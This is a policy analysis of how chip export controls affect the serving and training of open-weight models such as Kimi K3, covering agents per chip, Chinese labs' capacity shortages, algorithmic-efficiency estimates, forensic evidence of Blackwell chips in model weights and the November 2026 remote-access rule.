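Anyone can copy Kimi K3's weights as often as they like, but every copy that runs needs its own chips. A chip shortage will hardly affect a person who wants 200 answers, but it will affect a company that wants 100,000 agents working at once or a government that wants a model to read everyone's messages. The best reason to think that compute controls still bind after publication is that they may limit how much anyone can use the model, even though they can't take it away.

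### How many agents a chip can run

To measure how many agents a set of chips can serve, SemiAnalysis records the length and timing of volunteers' requests to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to its *AgentX Methodology*, the firm then sends other models requests of the same length, filled with placeholder text. The median request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Most of the input is the agent's own history, and the stored results of processing it take up a lot of memory. Each recorded session counts as one agent, even if it starts several helpers.

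According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — B200 vs B300*, K3 served about 19 agents on B200s and 10 on B300s, at 53 tokens a second each. SemiAnalysis doesn't state how many chips this took, but it was probably 16 B200s and 8 B300s. Those are the smallest standard setups that hold K3, and they fit the throughput SemiAnalysis reports per chip. Both setups would then serve about 1.2 agents per chip.

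SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — B200 vs GB300 NVL72* reports that a rack of 72 linked GB300 chips served about 220 agents at 72 tokens a second each, or about three agents per chip if the test used the whole rack. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200*, older H200s served only about one agent, presumably on at least 16 chips.

| | H200 | B200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per chip | 0.06 | 1.2 | 3 |
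| 16 chips | 1 | 19 | 49 |
| 750 chips | 47 | 890 | 2,300 |
| 100,000 chips | 6,300 | 120,000 | 310,000 |

Besides the chip counts, the table assumes that:

- every chip serves K3, with none idle, broken or busy with other work
- capacity grows in proportion to the number of chips, since separate copies of the model don't need to communicate
- agents behave like the recorded programming sessions, including their pauses
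- the software is as good as it was in August 2026

The last assumption matters a great deal. In *Kimi K3 from day zero*, the small hosting company Umans reports that its first setup on 16 B200s could safely run only two agents. With four or eight, the memory filled up and the agents stopped making progress. Another program had room for about 150 long sessions, but in a harsher test with no stored results to reuse, the chips produced at most about 430 output tokens a second, or fewer than three per session if divided among 150.

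The B200 numbers in the table may also be too high. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* gives about a third less throughput per chip at nearly the same speed per user.

The H200 numbers are probably too low. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, attribute the poor result partly to K3's size and partly to engineers at vLLM and Nvidia concentrating on newer chips. Someone with a lot of H200s would have good reason to tune the software themselves.

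A host that is short of chips can also take on more customers by making all of them wait longer. When each agent ran at 142 tokens a second, the B200s served about five agents instead of 19. A count of agents therefore means little without a speed, and Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) counts only agents that receive a guaranteed 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second.

At Nvidia's advertised speeds, the 12-million-TPP threshold allows about 330 B200s, enough for roughly 400 agents, or 200 GB300s, enough for roughly 600. But the threshold applies separately to each data centre or linked group, which leaves a larger gap for inference than for training. A training run has to combine its results, while agents doing unrelated work don't need to exchange data. A Chinese company could apparently rent 300 B200s from each of ten unconnected operators and run over 3,500 agents.

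SemiAnalysis puts the retail price of renting a B200 at $2.60 an hour, so an agent costs a little over $2 an hour. Renting 100,000 B200s would cost about $2.3 billion a year.

### Chinese laboratories that ran short

Several Chinese laboratories have had excellent models but too few chips to serve them. Moonshot AI launched K3 in mid-July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions on 19 July. The company said in its English notice that "demand has pushed close to the limits of our current capacity" over the previous 48 hours, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the leading US models.

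Moonshot's Chinese notice limited the suspension to consumers. According to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch* (2026), the company reserved all its available computing for existing subscribers. Liu and Zhang (2026) add in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge* that the company promised to reopen subscriptions gradually as new capacity arrived.

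The evidence on two other laboratories is second-hand, from a 2026 essay published by the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. After Zhipu released GLM-4.7 in December 2025, demand overwhelmed its servers, and it capped new sign-ups for its programming product at 20 per cent of the previous daily number. According to the essay, DeepSeek has repeatedly had periods of degraded service. The essay argues for stricter controls and gives no figures for DeepSeek, so it deserves less weight than Moonshot's own notices.

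Export controls may not have caused these shortages. Moonshot blamed demand far beyond its projections, and a surge in demand also led OpenAI, which faces no such controls, to pause new ChatGPT Plus subscriptions in November 2023. Moonshot also made the problem worse by launching a model as large as K3, which needs at least eight of Nvidia's newest chips per copy.

Controls make it harder for Chinese companies to recover from a surge in demand. An American company that runs short of chips can order more from Nvidia and wait its turn, while a Chinese company has to wait for a licence, rent chips abroad, or buy Chinese ones. According to the Asia Society essay, the most advanced process at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent, and the share of usable chips it produces is about a third of TSMC's.

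How much the controls contributed to the shortage depends on how many chips Moonshot would have bought in advance if it could have bought them freely. It may not have bought many more, since it had underestimated demand. Controls therefore probably explain little of the first weekend's shortage but more of any delay in ending it. Moonshot also ran short before BIS set its threshold for rented compute, and that threshold will make any future shortage harder to fix by renting abroad.

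Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, expected Moonshot to spend billions of dollars on chips and energy to serve K3 to millions of monthly users, according to The Korea Times. That is plausible if the users run agents. Suppose ten million people use K3 each month and 1 per cent of them are running one agent each at any moment. Serving them would take about 80,000 B300 chips, which would cost $2.1 billion a year at $3 an hour per chip.

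Short conversations need far fewer chips than agents do. *Kimi K3 DGX B300 inference benchmark* (2026), by Openzeka, a Turkish distributor of Nvidia's products, tested prompts and answers of about 128 tokens each. It estimated that eight B300s could serve 427 people if each person paused for 45 seconds between messages. At that rate, 100,000 active users would need fewer than 2,000 chips. Real conversations are longer and would need more chips, but agents still contribute much more to the shortage than chat does.

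### When capability comes from inference

Agents would need even more chips if models had to reason much longer to do their best work. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord drew out what this would mean for open-weight models soon after OpenAI released o1, which scores better the longer it reasons. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing longer reasoning with more pre-training:

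effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Using 100 times as much compute for inference on a task would improve the result about as much as using 25 times as much compute in pre-training.

A developer pays for pre-training once and everyone who downloads the weights benefits, but users must pay for their own inference on every task. If the newest abilities required 100 times as much inference, someone with a copy of the weights would still save the cost of training but could perform only 1 per cent as many tasks with the same chips. The 750 B200s in the table would run about nine agents instead of 890.

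Ord concludes that published weights would then be less useful, less dangerous and less strategically important, and that a thief would gain less by stealing a closed model's weights. In the summary of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, another version of the paper, Ord claims only that open-weight models would become "somewhat" less important.

The argument applies to heavy use. Ord points out that users can run 1,000 times the usual amount of inference on one hard problem and the usual amount on everything else. The computing for 200 answers about weapons, which costs about 44 cents, would cost $44 with 100 times as much inference. A person with one dangerous question can pay that more easily than a company with a million customers can multiply its whole bill by 100. Ord also notes that many methods stop improving beyond a certain point, however much compute the user adds.

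He also says the argument depends on where developers use the extra inference. If they use it during training, they can distill the results into a new model that needs less reasoning to reach the same answers, then repeat the process with that model.

Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In each round it played 25,000 games against itself, choosing moves using a long search through possible continuations. DeepMind then trained the model to predict what the search would find. After 40 days, the model had a rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional. With search it reached 5,185, far above any human.

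AlphaGo Zero supports both halves of Ord's argument. Anyone with a copy of the final weights could have played at professional level with very little compute, but reaching the system's full strength, about 2,000 Elo points higher, still required a search at every move.

Ord thought it far from clear that repeated rounds would work for language models, but developers have found other ways to get the same results with less inference. If costs keep falling 5- to 10-fold a year, as *The Price of Progress* measured, a task that takes 100 times the normal budget today will cost the normal amount in two to three years. Ord's argument is strongest for the newest abilities and weakens every year for any given ability.

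*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, can be read as making a similar argument about rival states. If other states can't stop a major power from building or stealing a frontier model, their remaining advantage is having more inference compute. Frontier training takes only a small share of the chips a large power needs for inference, so even a country with a serious chip shortage could gather enough to train a model and still lack enough to use it widely.

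On this view, publishing a model changes little between major powers, because they would have had one anyway. It matters more for weaker groups, which gain a model they could not have built. They still lack the chips for large operations but have more than enough to get instructions for a weapon.

### What scale decides

The amount of economic work that agents can do depends directly on how many are running. Agents running around the clock on 100,000 B200s would work as many hours as about half a million people working 40 hours a week. The 400 agents that a Chinese company could run on B200s under the rental threshold would match the hours of about 1,700 people. Hours are a crude measure, because agents are faster than people at some tasks and useless at others. Still, 400 agents could do a lot of one company's programming, but a company that wants to sell agents to a whole country needs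 tens of thousands of chips.

Automated AI research needs chips both to run the agents and to run their experiments. Venkat Somala argues in the newsletter ChinaTalk (Somala, in *Ban the H20*) that more inference lets a laboratory run more agents in parallel and explore more ideas, and that even a small early advantage could grow as the agents improve the next models. But extra agents are of little use if they have to wait for chips to test their ideas. A chip shortage may hurt automated research more than any other use, since chips used to serve customers are unavailable for research.

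The number of chips needed for mass surveillance depends on what the model does with the text. Suppose a government wants K3 to read 1,000 tokens a day from each of 100 million people. Reading 100 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which 600 H100s could perform in a day at 40 per cent of top speed. A small model with 4 billion active parameters, like Gemma 4 26B-A4B, would need only about 23 H100s, so chip controls can't stop a government from carrying out this kind of surveillance.

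If the government also wants K3 to write 1,000 tokens of analysis about each person every day, the chips have to produce about 1.2 million tokens a second. Umans' best setup produced 1,163 a second on 16 B300s, so the analysis would need about 16,000 B300s. The government could instead have a small model pick out the 1 per cent of people who seem most interesting and use K3 only on them. K3 would then need about 160 chips. A chip shortage would make surveillance cruder but would hardly prevent it.

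In an influence campaign, writing posts takes very little compute, as Puri calculated, but holding long personal conversations with a million people at once takes far more. If a small model is persuasive enough, even those conversations may fit on a modest cluster.

Military and intelligence work depends less on the country's total chip supply, because a government can give it priority. When Moonshot ran short, it served existing subscribers and turned new ones away. A government short of chips would presumably also ration them, supplying its intelligence agencies before its software companies. Export controls reduce the total supply, but the least urgent uses lose chips first, and these may be the uses that worried the exporting country least. A shortage limits military use only when that use needs a large share of the country's chips.

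### Hosts in other countries

Moonshot published K3's weights eight days after the July suspension, and from then on customers no longer depended on Moonshot's chips. Umans, which rents its chips from Amazon, had no agreement with Moonshot and no advance notice, but it had K3 running on the day of release and opened it to all its customers on 1 August. By then its main setup, two servers with eight B300s each, could serve 64 users at 32 tokens a second or more.

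This weakens the claim that chip controls limit the spread of Chinese models. Fedasiuk and the Asia Society essay both argue that controls make it harder for Chinese laboratories to serve users worldwide. Moonshot may well lose subscribers and revenue, but people outside China can get the same model from a host with plenty of chips. A company that can't serve everyone itself can publish the weights and let other people's data centres do it.

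Foreign hosts are less useful to the organisations targeted by the controls. If a host sold K3's output to Chinese companies on a large scale, the chips it used would presumably count towards the 12-million-TPP threshold, because the November rule covers providing models as well as chips. A Chinese intelligence agency is also unlikely to send its material to an American cloud company that can read it, so it still depends on chips that it or a trusted company controls.

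### Older, weaker and Chinese chips

Large-scale deployment doesn't require the best chips available. Somala argued in 2025 that US controls concentrated on arithmetic speed, which matters most for training, and neglected memory, which often matters more for inference. He estimated that chips use about 10 per cent of their arithmetic capacity when generating tokens, compared with 30 to 50 per cent in training.

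Somala's main example was the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within the US limits on sales to China. It has less than a sixth of an H100's arithmetic speed, but it has more memory (96 GB against 80) and reads from it faster. When serving few users at once, it could generate tokens about 20 per cent faster than an H100. Somala cites SemiAnalysis, which estimated that Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China.

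Twenty-four H20s have the same amount of memory as eight B300s, which is enough for one copy of K3. A million H20s could therefore hold about 42,000 copies. That would support 42,000 agents if each copy served one, as in the H200 test, or 420,000 if each served ten, as the B300s did. The higher number is optimistic, because 24 H20s have much less arithmetic capacity than eight B300s and the model would be spread over three servers. But even 42,000 agents would be a large workforce for a government's most important projects.

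Moonshot is also tuning its software for these chips. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026) reports that a program Moonshot published with K3 made an H20 process prompts 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast as before. The article also infers that K3 can run on other suppliers' chips, because Moonshot's tests included one. But those tests measured how well K3 could write code for the chips, not how fast K3 ran on them.

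Chinese chips are harder to judge. Somala reports that Huawei's Ascend 910C reached 60 per cent of an H100's inference performance after DeepSeek tuned its software, and that Huawei planned to make 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 of the weaker 910B in 2025. If 16 910Cs can hold K3, the 910Cs planned for that year would hold about 6,000 copies.

These plans are more than a year old, so current production may be very different. The Asia Society essay argues that China still lacks the fast memory and advanced packaging needed to make AI chips on anything like the American scale. The lack of fast memory especially matters for inference.

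Newer measurements also count against Somala's claim that older chips remain good at inference. He estimated that a chip one generation old delivers 60 to 70 per cent of the newest generation's performance. With K3, Umans got three times as many output tokens from each B300 as from each B200. In SemiAnalysis' tests of agents at 107 tokens a second, each GB300 processed about 170 times as many tokens as each H200, most of them input. Poor tuning must explain part of that gap, but more memory and faster links also help a great deal when a large model handles long conversations.

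The gap is much smaller for smaller models. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Quilici and colleagues found that H200s running it for a few users at a time were competitive with B200s on performance per dollar. The H200s fell behind when serving many users because they ran out of memory. Chinese laboratories can therefore partly make up for worse chips by building models that suit those chips.

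Deployers can also use chips that are unsuitable for frontier training. Somala describes Chinese "10,000-GPU clusters" that are really separate groups of chips in different places. A developer can't easily train one large model on them, but each group of a few dozen chips can run its own copy of a finished model.

US sales of better chips should ease the shortage further. The Trump administration has allowed sales of the H20 again, and since January 2026 BIS has reviewed applications for the H200 case by case. But the effect depends on how many licences BIS grants, and Moonshot still ran out of chips six months after the January decision. At the rate SemiAnalysis measured for K3, 100,000 H200s would add only about 6,300 agents, but they could add many more with better software or a model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

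The Asia Society essay reasonably argues that a company trying to serve the world needs a very large number of decent chips more than a few of the best ones, so these sales of chips a generation old still help it considerably. If the controls are meant to limit how widely Chinese companies can deploy AI, the quantity and memory of the chips sold matter at least as much as their arithmetic speed.

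## Whether chip controls hold back further frontier training

Compute controls have their best chance of binding on the training of new frontier models. Serving Kimi K3 to millions of people takes a great many chips, but the model already exists, while training its successor will take thousands of chips for months.

### What 750 H100s can train

The November 2026 rule lets a Chinese company rent up to about 750 H100s at one foreign site without a licence. At 40 per cent of top speed, those chips perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, a common length for a large training run. Training K3 took about five times as much, if Moonshot AI used 20 trillion tokens.

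| Model | Training compute | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2.788 million chip-hours | 5 months |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | about 50 years |

DeepSeek reported its GPU hours for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The other two figures are outside estimates. On these figures, the exempt cluster could reproduce a good open model from two years ago in less than half a year, but it could not come close to matching the largest known training run.

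These times cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it, which can take much more compute. But a developer could shorten the run by training with lower-precision numbers, because the same TPP threshold allows twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. A run that used 8 bits throughout could take half as long, though some steps usually need more precision.

### How quickly the requirement falls

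The table assumes that developers would repeat each run with the methods of its time, but better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute needed for the same result. DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours come to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of GPT-4's total, if the chips ran at 40 per cent of top speed. V3 came out 21 months after the original GPT-4 and beat it on most benchmarks. If that comparison is typical, the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level fell at least 2.5-fold a year.

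Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress across many models vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a nearly threefold reduction each year. The data end in 2023, before developers began the heavy reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

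*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of capability and compares their positions with the compute used to train them. Its central estimate is that methods improve 6-fold a year. Separating the effect of better methods from that of more compute requires knowing how much extra compute raises capability when the methods stay the same, and the paper had usable data on this for only three families of Meta's Llama models. Two families implied rates of 4- and 5-fold a year, and the third implied 20-fold. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

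The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes training after pre-training. For each level of capability, it tracks the models that reached that level with the least compute so far. In its estimates, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median, and 60-fold in an average weighted by the analyst's judgement. A commenter on the LessWrong version called 60-fold an overestimate and found 16- to 26-fold reasonable, or slightly high, as a measure of how fast the compute needed for a given benchmark score falls.

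Grok 4's training compute, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is about 215 times what the exempt cluster can perform in 90 days. The next table shows how long efficiency gains would take to close that gap.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until a 90-day run on 750 H100s is enough |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 7.7 years |
| 3-fold | 4.9 years |
| 6-fold | 3.0 years |
| 10-fold | 2.3 years |
| 16-fold | 1.9 years |
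| 60-fold | 1.3 years |

The uncertainty within a single estimate matters as much as the choice between estimates. The confidence interval in *Algorithmic progress in language models* alone gives a range of three to nine years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which reviews this research and calls much of the evidence shoddy, gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2- to 50-fold.

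A small cluster may also benefit less from these gains than a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested older and newer methods at several scales and found that the advantage of the newer ones grows with compute. According to Epoch AI's review, a modern model was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the advantage exceeds a factor of 20,000. If that pattern holds at larger scales, some of the measured progress came from leading developers using ever larger clusters, and a company held at 750 H100s would improve more slowly than the table suggests. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of what the exempt cluster can do in 90 days, so they are weak evidence about progress at that cluster's scale.

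Epoch AI's other explanation is that most of the progress may come from the enormous effort developers have put into better training data, including text written by other models. A company with few chips can buy, copy or distill data, so the threshold would do little to slow these gains.

### More developers reach a level, and the richest move on

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two consequences of falling training costs. The access effect is that reaching a given performance takes less money each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model each year, which also helps the largest developers.

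In their model, the price of hardware determines how many operations a developer's money buys, and the algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce. Improvements in both cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Only better algorithms let a Chinese company at the rental threshold train a more capable model. The threshold counts operations, so cheaper or faster chips save the company money but don't allow it more training. A developer in an unrestricted country benefits from both better algorithms and better chips, and no export rule would stop it from publishing the resulting model. At $3 per H100-hour, a training run the size of Grok 4's costs about a billion dollars. Pilz and colleagues cite research finding that hardware price performance doubles about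 every two years. Combined with algorithms that improve 3- to 6-fold a year, this would reduce the cost of training an equally good model to between $2 million and $14 million after three years.

The largest developers would have moved far ahead by then. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the biggest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year. Three more years at that rate would make those runs 125 times as large, and their developers would also have the better algorithms. Pilz and colleagues expect new capabilities, including dangerous ones, to appear first in these developers' models and then spread.

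They note that a capability can spread much sooner if a leading developer publishes its weights, because nobody then has to wait for training to become cheap. The years in the table matter mainly for models that developers keep closed. For everyone else, the wait depends on how soon a well-equipped laboratory trains and releases a comparable model.

### How far public models trail closed ones

Chinese laboratories publish the strongest open-weight models, so chip controls that slow these laboratories also delay the next model released to the public. On Epoch AI's index, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in early 2026.

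The cyberattack tests by UK AISI and its US counterpart CAISI suggest a longer lag. K3 first completed the attack on a simulated company network in July 2026, three months after Claude Mythos Preview, but it succeeded less often than Mythos Preview had and got less far on average. In July it had therefore still not caught up with the frontier of April. K3 never ran its own code on the target in the browser tests, so the lag there can't be measured until an open model begins to succeed.

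Closed models had solved AISI's hardened network by 1 December 2026. If open models of similar ability appear during 2027, as Peter Haigh expects, they will lag the closed models by anywhere from a month to just over a year.

The measures differ partly because they test different things. Epoch AI's index averages many benchmarks, most of them public, and developers can tune models for public tests. The government evaluators use private networks and tasks that take hundreds of steps, where one weakness can end an attempt. The lag also shrinks when a strong open model comes out and then grows until the next one, so a measurement made in the week of K3's release understates the usual lag. All these comparisons count from when a closed model becomes available to customers or evaluators, although its developer may have been using it for months by then.

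The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by about 0.35 points a year on their scale before April 2024 and about 0.69 afterwards. At the later rate, four months of progress would add about twice as much capability as before. They are cautious about this acceleration because their method detected one in 38 per cent of simulations that had none.

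### The chips behind Chinese open models

Whether export controls explain any of this lag depends on which chips the Chinese laboratories used. US officials have claimed that the laboratories had Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, which needs a licence for export to China. Kratsios's claim in July about Moonshot's GB300 servers was one example. According to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*, an unnamed senior official had earlier told Reuters that DeepSeek trained a model it was about to release on Blackwell chips, believed to be in Inner Mongolia. Neither official published any evidence.

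In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the research group Unemployment Labs, found evidence in the published weights. Before training starts, software sets a model's weights to seemingly random numbers derived from a single number called a seed. The chip splits this work among thousands of threads that run in parallel, and the number of threads depends on the chip's design.

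Kasanmascheff gives DePue's simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. If 48 workers fill in the model's initial numbers, the first worker's first three numbers go in positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, the same three numbers go in positions 1, 41 and 81. Training later changes most of the numbers but not all of them. For example, those reserved for symbols that never occur in the training text stay the same. Someone who finds the right seed can use the unchanged numbers to tell how many workers there were.

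DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout. Six models released since April 2026 matched Blackwell chips: DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot's K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. Earlier models from the same companies matched the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200.

He then repeated the process on real chips. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights exactly, and an H100 reproduced none. The reverse was true for the older DeepSeek-V3, where the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, according to iXBT's *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). A rented GB200 reproduced all of K3's surviving rows, though there were only 13 to test. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* reports that the method also gave the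 right answer for 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

This is strong evidence that the developers had access to Blackwell chips, at least for preparing the weights. An AMD chip with half its units switched off can produce the same layout, but DePue ruled that out for V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five. That explanation would hardly help the companies anyway, since the AMD chip is also restricted. Independent confirmation is still limited. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the results anonymously, and that by 14 November no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips.

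The traces are weaker evidence of which chips trained the models, because a company could prepare the weights on one machine and train them on another, though it would have little reason to. DePue's report, as quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), states that the findings do not establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them, or whether anyone broke the law. Renting Blackwell chips abroad was apparently legal when the companies trained these models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

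Chinese companies could import chips covertly or rent them. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* cites an Epoch AI estimate that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination. Malaysia imported about 275,000 more, many of which Chinese firms can rent. ChinaTalk estimates that rented capacity makes up 40 per cent of China's AI compute, while the Institute for Progress puts the share at 24 per cent.

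DePue also estimates that K3 needed about 4,500 chips, DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 3,000 and the five largest runs together about 12,000. DePue assumes that the companies trained on the same kind of chip that left the traces, and is not confident in the numbers. If they are roughly right, K3's final run used about 0.2 per cent as many chips as smugglers brought into China in two years. Controls that stopped nine-tenths of the smuggling would still have left enough chips for dozens of runs of that size, unless other buyers outbid the companies.

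### Two readings of the same lag

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the controls have failed. They write that the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed after three years of tighter restrictions. They suspect the controls sped this up by pushing China to build cheaper, open and self-sufficient technology. They also point out that after Washington approved sales of the H200, the Chinese government discouraged its laboratories from buying it, which a country desperate for chips would be unlikely to do.

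Supporters of controls can accept the same facts and conclude that the gap would have closed without the controls. Chinese laboratories have strong researchers, publish excellent work and learn from American models through distillation. They may still be some months behind their American rivals because they have much less compute. They apparently went to trouble and expense to get Blackwell chips, which suggests they think better chips matter.

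The traces in the weights count against one part of Graylin and Rosenwasser's case, because China's technology is not yet self-sufficient if its strongest models depend on Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) gives a best guess that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. There are exceptions. Meituan, for example, says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on its own specialised chip clusters.

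But the traces also weaken the claim that controls held these laboratories back, since the laboratories seem to have got the chips anyway. The newest models that DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun matched only Hopper chips. Zhipu still made GLM-5.2, which was the strongest open model for cyberattacks until K3 overtook it. The two models differ in many ways, so the chips may have had little to do with K3's lead.

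The history since 2022 mostly shows how leaky chip controls affect frontier training. It isn't enough to determine what tight controls would have done.

A rough calculation gives some idea. Suppose controls cut a laboratory's training compute by a certain factor, while better methods reduce the compute needed for a given model by another factor each year. The laboratory then has to wait until the methods have made up for the cut:

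delay in years = log(cut in compute) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

| Yearly efficiency gain | Delay if compute is halved | Delay if compute falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8 months | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 5 months | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 3 months | 10 months |

The formula assumes that the laboratory can only wait for better methods. If its supply of chips also grows, the delay is shorter. A permanent cut delays each new model by about the same number of months, so the delay grows only if the cut keeps getting deeper.

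The formula implies that laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute should trail by about a year or more, yet the best open models trailed by only about four months on Epoch AI's index. Distillation may explain some of the difference, as may benchmark scores that overstate what the open models can do. Moonshot and DeepSeek may also have had more chips than outsiders thought. Whatever the explanation, a laboratory can apparently make up for at least part of a large compute shortage, so the table's delays look like upper estimates.

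### What the November 2026 rule could change

The rule restricts what was the easiest legal route. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, told ChinaTalk that the exempt amount is small compared with the thousands or even hundreds of thousands of chips used to train or run frontier models. If DePue's estimate is right, K3's final run used 14 to 22 times as many chips as the rule lets a Chinese company rent at one site without a licence, depending on the type of Blackwell chip.

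The rule also reaches chips that are already abroad. A foreign data centre needs authorisation if it later starts using its chips to provide more than the permitted compute, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Without this provision, the hundreds of thousands of chips in Malaysia would have stayed available for years. Suppliers also can't easily plead ignorance, because "knowledge" in the rule includes awareness of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

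If Chinese laboratories lost all their rented capacity abroad and replaced none of it, they would have between three-fifths and three-quarters of their current compute. Under the formula, that would delay their next models by about one to six months. By the same calculation, a laboratory that had trained on 4,500 rented Blackwell chips and was left with only the exempt amount would fall behind by one to three years. The shorter delay is more likely for the industry as a whole, because companies can move their most important training to the chips they still have and postpone other work.

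Chinese companies can probably replace some of the lost capacity, too. The rule's largest gap is that it regulates only chips that leave the United States, so it does not apply to data centres there. McGuire expects Chinese companies to move their rented computing from Malaysia to Northern Virginia, the largest US data-centre cluster, until the Commerce Department closes the gap, which he says it already has the authority to do. Tom's Hardware cites a recent deal between Tencent and the American company Oracle as evidence that US firms may still rent to Chinese customers.

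A Chinese laboratory that trains in Virginia would be easier for the US government to monitor and cut off than one that trains in Johor, Malaysia. Some companies will consider Virginia too risky because the government might close the gap in its rules halfway through a training run. But an open-weight model trained in Virginia would be just as available to the public as one trained in Malaysia.

Smugglers can also adapt. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were among the eight largest importers of AI chips, and their new licence requirements should make smuggling through them harder. McGuire expects smuggling to move to countries such as Bhutan or Nepal. He would prefer the US government to have at least some information about every purchase worth hundreds of millions of dollars, anywhere in the world. He says the Trump administration has so far not enforced the anti-smuggling rules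 it inherited.

The rule also tightens control over chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. According to McGuire, any Chinese designer now needs a licence to have TSMC make a chip with a 14-nanometre or more advanced process, even a chip for a phone. He says Chinese companies had illicitly obtained millions of chips from TSMC. If the tighter control works, domestic chips will take longer to replace rented ones.

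No one can yet observe the effects. Laboratories could finish a good deal of training before the February 2027 deadline for existing suppliers. Financial Express reports DePue's estimate that K3 and V4-Pro each took two to three months, and developers need further time for reinforcement learning and testing. Models whose training the rule interrupted are therefore unlikely to appear before mid-2027. By then BIS may have granted licences generously, a court may have struck down part of the rule, or Trump may have traded it away. Julian Gewirtz, another former member of Biden's National Security Council, pointed out that Trump was about to meet Chinese leaders who want the rule gone, and that he seemed unaware his administration had just issued it.

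### What a delay is worth

If the controls cause a delay of months rather than years, their value depends on how people use that time. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that the cost of reaching any given capability falls so quickly that governments can't keep it from spreading for long, and that trying to do so would require increasingly intrusive controls. But there is a period between when a leading developer first shows that something is possible and when almost anyone can do it. She calls this period an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to prepare.

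Even without controls, there is usually some buffer between the first model with a new ability and the first public model that matches it, because the first is usually expensive and closed. Chip controls can lengthen this buffer if they delay the public model. On this view, a policy that delays open models by six months has not failed just because they are eventually released.

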